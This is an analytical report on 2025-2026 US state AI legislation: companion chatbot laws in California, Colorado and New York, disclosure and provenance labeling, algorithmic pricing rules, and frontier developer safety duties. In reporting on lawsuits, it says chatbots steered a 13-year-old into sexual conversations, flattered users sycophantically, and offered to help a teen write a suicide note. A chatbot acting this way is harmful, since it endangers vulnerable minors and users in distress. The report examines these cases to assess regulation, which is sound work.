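Character.AI, the service that hosted Emilie, also faced claims from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that chat logs on her phone showed chatbots steering her into sexual conversations that she at first asked them to stop. The company settled with her family and several others in January 2026. Juliana's mother had asked Colorado legislators for a law to make chatbots safer for minors, and they passed one in May.

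### Why chatbots became the busiest subject

By September, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Some of the lawsuits concern general assistants rather than companion apps. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the family of a 36-year-old Florida man is suing Google over Gemini. Forty-two attorneys general had already warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies might break consumer protection law, according to *AI chatbots face rising legal and legislative scrutiny* (2026).

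Legislators in both parties could respond quickly because California and New York had given them templates in 2025. President Trump's order against state AI laws also made an exception for child safety. According to NPR, technology companies preferred some of these bills to stricter ones and helped write many of them. Consumer advocates regard California's 2025 law, the usual template, as friendly to the industry.

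By July 1, Brennen had counted 14 laws from eight Republican-led and six Democratic-led states, out of more than 100 bills. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 bills in 37 states. California's Senate Bill 1119, signed on September 10, brings the year's total to at least 15 laws. A New York bill that passed unanimously in June would add another, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it as of mid-July.

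*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists such laws in 12 states as of September 1, ten of them new in 2026. Its count is lower than Brennen's, even with the two 2025 laws included, probably because Brennen also counted "similar laws" and the paper puts laws on mental health chatbots in a separate group. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The other nine take effect in 2027, so the year's most active area of AI legislation had created few new duties by the time law firms wrote their summer summaries.

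### What counts as a companion chatbot

These laws apply to the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model (Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). Whether a law covers a product depends mostly on how it defines a companion chatbot, and states use several definitions.

California's 2025 Senate Bill 243 covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations (LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025)). New York uses more specific criteria, such as whether the system asks the user emotion-based questions. Bills in several other states cover products that the developer designed or marketed to simulate a relationship, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026).

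Colorado has one of the broadest definitions. Its House Bill 26-1263 covers any AI system that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" (Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026)). Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use similar wording, and Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in the same group. The definitions in these states can cover products that are not companions in the ordinary sense.

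#### A customer-service bot

California's law excludes chatbots used only for customer service. Colorado's exempts services designed for a "narrow and discrete topic", but limits the exemption if the service produces sexually explicit material or dialogue about suicide, self-harm or harming others. If a furniture retailer's delivery chatbot runs on a general language model and will discuss anything, it could come under the Colorado law when a teenager tells it about wanting to die. The retailer can reduce that risk by restricting the bot to deliveries, though it would be perverse for the retailer to lose the exemption over a brief referral to a crisis line.

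Hawaii is the only one of the 12 states without an exception for business or other narrow uses, according to Tobey and colleagues. A retailer there would have to argue that its delivery bot does not meet the definition.

#### A game character

California's law excludes video game characters that are limited to replies about the game. The character must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to sustain a conversation unrelated to the game. An innkeeper in a fantasy game that usually talks about quests and room prices does not qualify if a player can get it to discuss the player's parents' divorce.

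The game company could still argue that the innkeeper is not a companion chatbot, for example because it forgets the player between sessions. That argument is weaker if the innkeeper remembers the player's name and asks how she has been. In Colorado the company would have to show that a fantasy world is a "narrow and discrete topic", which would be hard if the innkeeper can improvise on almost any subject.

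#### A general assistant that a teenager confides in

A 15-year-old might start using a general assistant for homework and, after a few months, be telling it every night about his loneliness. Colorado's definition easily covers the assistant. California's probably does too, because it depends on what the system can do, and an assistant with memory can sustain a relationship however the company markets it. The exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots used for nothing else. Under a definition based on the developer's intent, the company could argue that it sells a homework and office tool, and it might well win.

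This is the most important of the three cases because Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, an all-purpose assistant. People often use such assistants as companions, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Yet some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots, NPR reported. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found one such exception, for web applications, in similar bills in several states and warned that it could exempt Google and Meta. A law with a broad definition may therefore still exclude widely used chatbots.

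### The duties that began in 2025

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026. The two new laws in the table go considerably further.

| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 (2025) | California, SB 1119 (2026) | Colorado, HB 26-1263 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | Regular notices to all users | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Periodic notices to children during long sessions | Notice to users, with added disclosures for minors |
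| Self-harm | Detect signs and refer to crisis services | Protocol with crisis referral, published online | Adds a parental alert or direct helpline access if the threat is imminent | Protocol, with escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| Sexual content and minors | No special rule | Measures against explicit images and direct encouragement | Also covers obscene matter and simulated romance | Measures against explicit sexual conduct and intimate depictions |
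| Age check | None | None | Check ages or protect everyone as a child | Estimate ages |
| Reports and audits | None | Yearly report from July 2027 | Audit every two years, the first due by 2029 for existing products | Yearly report to the attorney general |
| Main duties start | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

California's SB 243 requires operators to give adults notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so an app that presents itself as a cartoon character may never have to display one. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law also requires a reminder every three hours, which a minor who stops sooner will not see. New York's notices must interrupt sustained use by users of any age, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025).

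All 12 states require a protocol for suicide and self-harm, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Most protocols need only refer the user to a crisis service. Tobey and colleagues report that Oregon also requires the operator to use clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. This requirement is valuable because a referral costs the operator nothing and the user can ignore it.

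SB 243's limits on sexual content leave a large gap for sexual role-play in text. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit *visual* material for a known minor or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, and text role-play need not involve either. The conversations on Juliana Peralta's phone might have fallen outside the rule, depending on exactly what the chatbots wrote. New York's 2025 law imposes no special duties toward minors.

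From July 2027, California operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data. A large number of referrals could mean that many users are in danger or that the software is quick to issue them. Operators do not have to report what happened to users afterwards.

### What California added in 2026

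SB 1119, officially "Adam's Law", replaces SB 243's short list of duties toward minors with a full set of rules for designing a chatbot that children use. The signed text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. (GovBuddy's own summary mentions yearly risk assessments and an annual public report by the attorney general, but neither is in the signed text.)

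By default, a child can use the operator's companion chatbots for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot may not send push notifications or, in most cases, carry memories from one conversation into the next. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

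SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but its own protections for children do not begin until July 1, 2027. For those six months, California would have no three-hour reminder and no chatbot-specific limit on sexual images for minors. The general notice, the self-harm protocol and criminal laws on child sexual abuse material would remain.

#### Independent audits

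An operator that lets children use its chatbot must have an outside auditor check its compliance with the act every two years. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the product's launch if that is later. An operator must also commission an audit before a major update if its risk assessment shows that the update would increase the risk to children. None of the chatbot laws that states had passed by October 2025 required risk assessments or audits, according to MLex.

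The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can obtain the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The act contains two versions of the audit section, and the shorter one applies because California also enacted Assembly Bill 1405, a law on AI auditing. The longer version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, a requirement the official digest still mentions.

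Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue do not need an audit until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but children may be at greater risk on a small companion app than on a big company's assistant. Character.AI, which sold at auction for about $32 million, would probably qualify unless its new owner is a much larger business, but it would still have to follow the other rules.

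#### The right to sue

Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can sue the operator, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. According to WilmerHale, SB 1119 was the only one of California's 2026 AI and privacy bills to create such a right. SB 243 already let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation without proving that much damage. SB 1119 covers many more kinds of conduct but has no minimum award.

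If a chatbot simulates a romance with a 14-year-old for weeks and she becomes seriously ill with anxiety, her parents could sue the operator. The act requires the operator to take "reasonable measures" against simulated romance, so the parents would have to show that its measures were inadequate and that the failure caused the harm. A record of the messages alone would not be enough to win. The parents could not sue merely because the operator skipped its risk assessment or audit, but public prosecutors could. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

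### What Colorado added in 2026

Colorado's act passed the House 42 to 22 and the Senate 24 to 11, facing much more opposition than the automated decisions act of the same month. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, said the drafters had worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement (KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026)).

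The operator must estimate its users' ages. For those it knows to be minors, it may not use points or rewards to encourage more use, and must take measures against explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. It must also offer minors or their parents tools to manage privacy and account settings. California, by contrast, sets limits on time and memory that only a parent can lift.

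The term "emotional dependence" is difficult to apply. The act does not define it, nor do several other states' laws, according to a July 2026 letter from the Future of Privacy Forum to the state's attorney general. If a chatbot tells a lonely boy that it will miss him when he logs off, the reply plausibly simulates dependence. The reply "I'm glad you told me" probably does not, even though it may lead him to return every night.

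The attorney general's August draft rules tried to make some of the duties more specific. Once the operator determined or estimated that a user was a minor, it would have to keep a notice on screen for the whole conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, in text at least as large as the rest of the interface (MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*). The draft also treated a conversation as continuous if it resumed after a pause, moved to a new thread or switched to another chatbot character, so a teenager could not reset the elapsed time by switching characters.

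An operator would have to escalate its response if signs of suicidal thinking recurred or if a validated screening method showed a heightened risk. The Colorado Department of Law gave the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical questionnaire, as an example of such a method. Clinicians normally ask patients these questions directly, so the scale may be less accurate when an operator applies it to scattered remarks in a chat.

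The act bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of a doctor, therapist, lawyer or dietitian. The Colorado Department of Law's draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), would make this depend on what a reasonable user would believe, and is meant to separate false claims from role-play. A chatbot playing a surgeon in a hospital drama should comply, but the chatbot Emilie probably would not.

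Colorado requires operators to describe their self-harm protocols in a yearly report to the attorney general, who can also require figures on how well the safeguards work. These requirements could make Colorado's reports more useful than California's counts of referrals. Operators should check the August draft against the final rules before January 1.

### The dispute over age checks and parental control

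Under SB 243, the duties toward minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors. An operator may not know if it never asks users' ages or if a child lies. Without age checks, the companies that do the least to learn users' ages have the fewest duties, which is child-safety groups' best argument for such checks. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, called New York's pending bill "the strongest youth AI protections in the country" and accused technology companies of killing or gutting bills elsewhere. The New York bill would require operators to use age-assurance methods, and the attorney general would write the rules (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026)).

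Brennen found in July that Republican-backed bills were more likely than Democratic ones to include strong age verification and parental oversight. California's law has since made that partisan difference less clear. A Democratic legislature passed it, with a final Senate vote of 39 to 0, and it gives parents more control than Colorado's law does.

The privacy objection is that an operator cannot identify children without checking every user. Software may estimate age from a face, a voice or typing patterns, or infer it from account history and financial transactions. People tell chatbots private things, so linking those conversations to a face scan or identity document makes a leak more harmful. The Future of Privacy Forum urged Colorado to accept an age signal from the user's device or app store so that operators would not need to collect more data.

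California starts with such a signal. If none is available, the operator can either follow the age-checking rules for social media or skip age checks and give every user the protections for children. Skipping the checks also protects privacy, but it subjects adults to the time limits. In April, CalChamber's coalition letter on SB 1119 (2026) argued that a bill on children's safety should not create duties toward adults. The signed version lets the operator choose whether to extend the protections to adults, which seems a fair answer, although small companies may find age checks difficult.

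A device signal is the least intrusive way to check age and probably the easiest to evade. If a father sets up a tablet in his own name and gives it to his daughter, the chatbot will treat her as an adult. Face estimation might detect that she is a minor, but it would reduce other users' privacy. Georgia limits this tradeoff by requiring age estimation only in proportion to the risk that users can reach sexually explicit features.

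Free-speech objections apply to both age checks and content limits. An adult who wants to ask about depression or an abusive partner may stay silent if she must prove her age first, and teenagers also have a right to receive lawful information. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, but states may lawfully keep pornography from minors, and they may not do the same with most of what a general assistant writes. The Business Council of New York State argued that New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That could happen if operators find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to comply. Connecticut's law creates a similar incentive by forbidding operators to offer minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain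 harmful interactions, since few companies can promise that a language model is incapable of them.

Parental control is also an imperfect safeguard. Parents can notice signs that a company cannot, such as a child withdrawing from friends, but involving them could endanger a teenager who is confiding in a chatbot about violence at home. SB 1119 partly accounts for this risk. An operator that sees an imminent threat of suicide can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of alerting a parent, and it may alert a parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child. The default settings have no such exception, so a 17-year-old with an unhelpful parent remains subject to the two-hour limit.

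States could avoid the age question by making chatbots safer for all users. EPIC (2026) proposed a model bill that does this by treating chatbots as products, like car airbags. The Florida man in the Gemini case was 36, so a rule for minors would not have protected him. This approach works well for self-harm protocols and rules against false medical claims, though it works poorly for limits on romance and usage time, which many people would want for a 13-year-old but few adults would accept.

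### Evidence on harms and on notices

The lawsuits show that chatbots can behave dangerously. According to NPR, ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine write a suicide note. Chat logs are better evidence of such conduct than a witness's memory, but they do not show how often it happens or whether the person would otherwise have lived. Vulnerable people may seek out chatbots because they are already in distress, and a settlement is not a finding that the product caused a death.

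Researchers do not yet know how large the wider effects are. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) wrote that the full effects of people turning to AI instead of human connection "are unknown", but noted that many studies point to the chatbots' addictive nature. This evidence is enough to justify a self-harm protocol, which costs little and targets the worst outcome. The case for a two-hour limit is weaker because it assumes that time spent is a good measure of harm, when a disturbing conversation can take only ten minutes.

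Notices probably do not prevent much of this harm. They correct the belief that the chatbot is human, but a teenager can know that it is software and still depend on it. Character.AI openly offered its products as AI characters, so Juliana Peralta would have learned little from a label. Colorado's regulators wanted their draft rules to allow for improvements based on tests of whether users stay aware that they are talking to AI. Those tests could show that a notice keeps users aware of this without showing that it makes them safer.

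Crisis referrals have a better rationale, since they offer help when a person mentions suicide. Google said that Gemini had referred the Florida man to a crisis hotline. He still died, so referrals can fail, but one case doesn't show how often they succeed. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that software is more likely to recognize explicit statements than indirect ones. An operator may have to analyze a great deal of private conversation to find the indirect ones.

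## Disclosure of AI use, AI-generated content and algorithmic prices

Companion chatbot laws require a notice that the user is talking to software. States also have disclosure rules for ordinary commerce, which cover four facts: that a customer is dealing with AI, that an image or recording was made by AI, what data trained a model, and that an algorithm set a price. These duties fall on different businesses. If the furniture retailer puts a chatbot on its website, it may have to tell shoppers that the chatbot is AI, while the company that built the underlying model has to publish a summary of the training data.

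| Fact to disclose | Main law | Who must disclose it | How | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is dealing with AI | Utah, SB 149 (2024), narrowed by SB 226 (2025) | Sellers and licensed professionals | On request, or up front in high-risk exchanges | May 1, 2024; narrowed May 7, 2025 |
| AI made or altered an image, video or recording | California, SB 942, amended by SB 1000 | Makers of public generative AI systems | Hidden data in the file and a free tool to read it | August 2, 2026; amended September 30 |
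| What data trained the model | California, AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI systems | Summary on a website | January 1, 2026 |
| An algorithm used personal data to set the price | New York, Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Sellers | Notice beside the price | November 10, 2025 |

### Utah's duty to admit to using AI

Under Utah's 2024 act, a business had to disclose that it was using AI if a customer asked. People in licensed occupations, such as accountants, psychologists and nurses, had to disclose it without being asked. The act was due to expire in May 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains, and legislators narrowed these duties when they renewed it.

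The duty to answer now covers only consumer transactions. It used to extend to dealings with employees and other businesses, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) also requires the customer to make a "clear and unambiguous request". Typing "Are you a real person?" meets that standard, but typing "You sound like a robot" probably does not.

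Licensed professionals must now disclose their use of AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions. These involve sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. For example, an accountant's chatbot can give the office's opening hours without a notice, but the accountant must disclose the use of AI before the chatbot advises a client on a tax debt.

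A business can avoid enforcement of both duties if its AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the exchange and throughout. For the furniture retailer, a permanent line reading "AI assistant" above the chat window should be enough. Otherwise, the state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $5,000 for violating an order.

The act's liability rule may matter more to businesses than its notice requirements. A company accused of breaking a consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. If a retailer's chatbot invents a lifetime guarantee, the retailer is in the same position as if a salesperson had invented it.

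In September 2026, California adopted Assembly Bill 1609, which requires large businesses to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). They must also make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment. The second duty is likely to help customers more, since someone with a missing delivery usually knows they are talking to a chatbot and wants a person who can find it. Steptoe lists similar disclosure bills in Illinois and Massachusetts as failed.

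### Utah's AI office and temporary relief from rules

The state AI office that the 2024 act set up runs a "learning laboratory", which studies specific uses of AI and recommends legislation. The office can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company. The agreement lets the company use AI despite a rule that might otherwise prevent it, or reduces the company's fines during a trial period.

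Suppose a startup wants its software to perform a task that a state rule reserves for a licensed professional. To get an agreement that waives or modifies the rule under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the startup must show that it has the expertise and money to run a trial, that the potential benefits to consumers outweigh the risks, that it can monitor and minimize those risks, and that the trial is suitably small. The agreement may limit the number of users or the geographic area. The office audits the company and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. All laws that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still apply.

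House Bill 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), expanded the program. Since May 6, 2026, the office has also been able to sign joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing law applies to a product without relaxing it. Such an agreement may be enough for a company whose lawyers cannot tell whether an old licensing rule covers software. Agreements of either kind last up to 12 months, and the office can now extend them twice instead of once, for a total of up to three years.

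The 2025 act repeals the office's chapter of the Utah Code on July 1, 2027. A company that begins a three-year trial now therefore depends on the legislature to renew the program. The disclosure duties are in a different chapter, and the act sets no expiry date for them.

### Why Utah counts as a leader

Utah's 2026 session produced one law with substantial duties for technology companies, House Bill 276, which the governor signed on March 24. It applies to online platforms with at least two million monthly users. According to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 276* (2026), these platforms must detect provenance data, meaning embedded information about where a file came from, and let users see it. Starting in 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must add such data to what new devices capture. California had imposed very similar duties the year before.

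Other Utah bills failed. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that House Bill 286, which would have required safety plans from frontier developers, never got a final House vote after the White House opposed it. A bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Senate Bill 293, which would have stopped businesses from using personal data to set individual prices, died when the session ended, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Pricing Data Amendments* (2026).

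Utah counts as a leader because it acted early and because its AI office gives other legislatures an alternative to Colorado's model. Through the office, officials can watch a product in use before they decide whether it needs a rule. This makes Utah worth studying, but it requires much less work from retailers than California does.

### California's hidden labels

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires makers of generative AI systems to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems produce and to give the public a free tool for checking such files. The act was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to August 2. It was therefore not yet in effect in July, when Epstein Becker Green told clients that consumer transparency laws already were.

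Fifty-nine days after the act took effect, Newsom signed Senate Bill 1000, which changed it immediately. The act had covered only systems with more than one million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this threshold, so a student whose image generator has forty users in California now has the same basic duties as a large company. Summaries written before October that describe the act as a law for large providers are out of date.

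The hidden data must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and whether the system created or altered the file. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Small providers can refer users to a qualifying outside tool instead of building their own, which reduces the burden of losing the threshold.

Minor modifications, such as cropping or changing color, do not require a label. The file needs no AI data if the furniture retailer uses AI to brighten a photograph of a sofa, but it does if the software adds a window and a view of the sea. Turning a gray sofa green is harder to classify because a literal reading of "changes to color" would exempt it, even though it changes what the customer thinks is for sale.

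In these examples, the provider of the image software is responsible for the label. If the retailer offers shoppers an app that draws furniture in their living rooms, and it built the generator itself, it is now a covered provider even if few people use the app. If it licensed the generator and modified it so that the labels disappeared, the generator's provider would have 72 hours after learning of this to end the license or notify the retailer. The retailer would then have 96 hours to fix the app or withdraw it. AB 853 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a provider that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $150,000.

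#### Why California dropped the visible label

SB 942 originally required providers to offer users a visible label as well, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic. TechNet, an industry group, called visible labeling unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from.

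Becker's concern is reasonable, but hidden data will raise the same problem once websites display it. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 requires social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users to show whether a file contains provenance data. Users will then see a mark on some AI images but not on others.

The committee's analysis also found that a screenshot or file compression can remove hidden marks. A malicious user can also run a genuine photograph through an AI system that adds only the mark, and then use the mark to discredit the photograph. A missing mark therefore proves very little, and the presence of a mark is good but not conclusive evidence. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that Newsom also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, though a ban will not deter people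 who are already committing fraud.

### Summaries of training data

Since January 1, 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers who offer Californians a generative AI system released or substantially modified since 2022 to post a high-level summary of its training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the kinds of data and the collection period. It must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data. The act exempts a few systems, including those built solely for security or for flying aircraft.

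A novelist could use such a summary to learn that a developer trained its model on copyrighted books, but probably not whether hers were among them, because the act does not require a list of works. A fuller list would help her more but also reveal more to competitors. xAI has challenged the act in court.

The act can also bind businesses that do not think of themselves as developers, because it counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a substantial modification. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on ten years of customer emails and puts the model on its website has to publish a summary, but one that only connects a vendor's model to its catalog probably does not.

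### Invented actors and copied people in advertising

California's Senate Bill 1050, which Newsom signed on September 16, 2026, requires advertisements that prominently include a "synthetic performer" to disclose this clearly. A synthetic performer is a figure or voice that appears human, is at least partly created with generative AI, and is not recognizable as any real person. New York passed a similar law in 2025, but Tobey and colleagues point out that California's also covers audio-only advertisements, such as a radio spot with an AI voice.

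SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed the bill. The advertising industry argued that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). Adding a line of text seems a small burden. The stronger objection is that an AI-generated couple on a sofa misleads buyers no more than two hired actors do. The label makes more sense when the AI-generated person claims to have used the product.

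Senate Bill 1111, by contrast, covers AI copies of real people. It adds digital replicas to two existing laws against unauthorized impersonation. The governor's office announced on September 30 that Newsom had approved changes to the civil and criminal laws on likeness and false impersonation, a description that matches this bill. He had vetoed an earlier bill that would have extended the state's right of publicity to replicas and required AI tools to carry warnings. If the retailer wants to show a famous actor's replica on its sofa, it needs the actor's permission, even if it discloses that the image is AI-generated.

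### Prices set by algorithms

New York requires sellers to disclose personalized pricing, such as charging a shopper more because her browsing history suggests she has just moved house. The seller must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters near the price. The rule does not cover dynamic pricing that applies to all shoppers, such as raising every sofa's price on a busy Saturday. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

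Shoppers cannot tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people, or which data the seller used. It might drive away a customer who was about to receive a discount. It could still discourage sellers from personalizing prices at all, because few want the notice next to their products.

Connecticut and Nebraska appear to have gone further in 2026. Brennen describes their laws as limiting or regulating AI-enabled dynamic pricing and groups consumer disclosure requirements separately, so New York's notice may not be enough for sellers in those states. Utah's Senate Bill 177 proposed the exact wording of New York's notice, with an exception for loyalty discounts, according to the Better Utah Institute. Bills to ban personalized pricing failed in Illinois, as did a New York bill to ban it in food and drug stores.

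California has addressed a different problem, competitors using software to coordinate their prices. Assembly Bill 325 extended the state's antitrust law to algorithmic pricing from January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Disclosure would not protect shoppers from this practice because they would have no cheaper store to go to.

### An email that a person edits

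Suppose a customer complains about a late sofa. The retailer's service agent asks AI to draft a reply, corrects the delivery date, adds an apology and sends the email under her own name.

In Utah, a retailer's worker who reads and changes an AI-drafted reply before sending it probably doesn't have to disclose the AI, even if the customer asks. The state's definition covers systems that are designed to simulate conversation with a consumer and that produce their output with "limited or no human oversight", and her review probably counts as oversight. If she instead sent 400 drafts an hour without opening them, the retailer could hardly claim that she was overseeing the software. It would then have to answer truthfully if a customer asked whether a human had written the reply.

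California's labeling requirements do not apply, because they cover images, video and audio but not text. AB 1609 probably doesn't apply either, since the representative is a person. If the email contains an AI-generated picture of a replacement sofa, the provider of the image tool must embed the hidden data, and the representative doesn't have to do anything.

Editing a draft has less effect on the duty to disclose an algorithmic price. If the draft offers a New York customer a sofa for $840, and software calculated that price from the customer's purchase history, the retailer must include the pricing notice however much the agent rewrites the rest. If the agent discards that figure and chooses $800 herself, the retailer can argue that no algorithm set the price. That argument is weaker if the agent simply took $40 off the software's figure.

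### Whether labels change what people believe or do

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When they identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers became curt and considered the same bot less knowledgeable. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who are used to AI may react less strongly now. But it suggests why a business might not disclose a chatbot until a customer asks, which Utah's law generally allows.

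Labels on content have smaller effects, and they do not help people tell true content from false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, so a label on the service agent's edited email might mislead the customer about how much work the agent had done.

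Labels may also fail to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and an AI label made no significant difference, even though nearly all the participants believed it. The two studies might disagree because people can judge an argument for themselves but often have to take a headline on trust.

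Becker's worry about unlabeled content has some experimental support. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. Those warnings came from fact-checkers, and an AI label is a weaker signal, so the effect may be smaller for AI images. California will have better evidence after January, when the large platforms must start showing users provenance data.

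## Safety duties and outside audits for AI developers

California's law on catastrophic risk, Senate Bill 53, applies in full to perhaps half a dozen companies, and similar laws in New York and Illinois apply to the same companies. California's labeling law is broader and covers even a small image generator made by a student.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are nearly identical in the California act (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second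 would take over 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

None of the acts names a company. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says Anthropic and OpenAI are above the revenue threshold, and the law firm Akerman cites xAI and OpenAI as examples of frontier developers. Google almost certainly qualifies too. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have submitted the disclosure statements due from January 2027, which will confirm that the companies listed are covered.

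The furniture retailer probably doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's frontier model on its customers' emails. California and New York define the developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold for a frontier model. The wording is open to some argument, because the computing counted toward that threshold includes later modifications to the model.

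A new laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $200 million a year and trains one of the world's most powerful models would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework. It would not owe a civil penalty even if it failed to report an incident, because the civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers.

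Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need regulation. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

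### How three states arrived at one model

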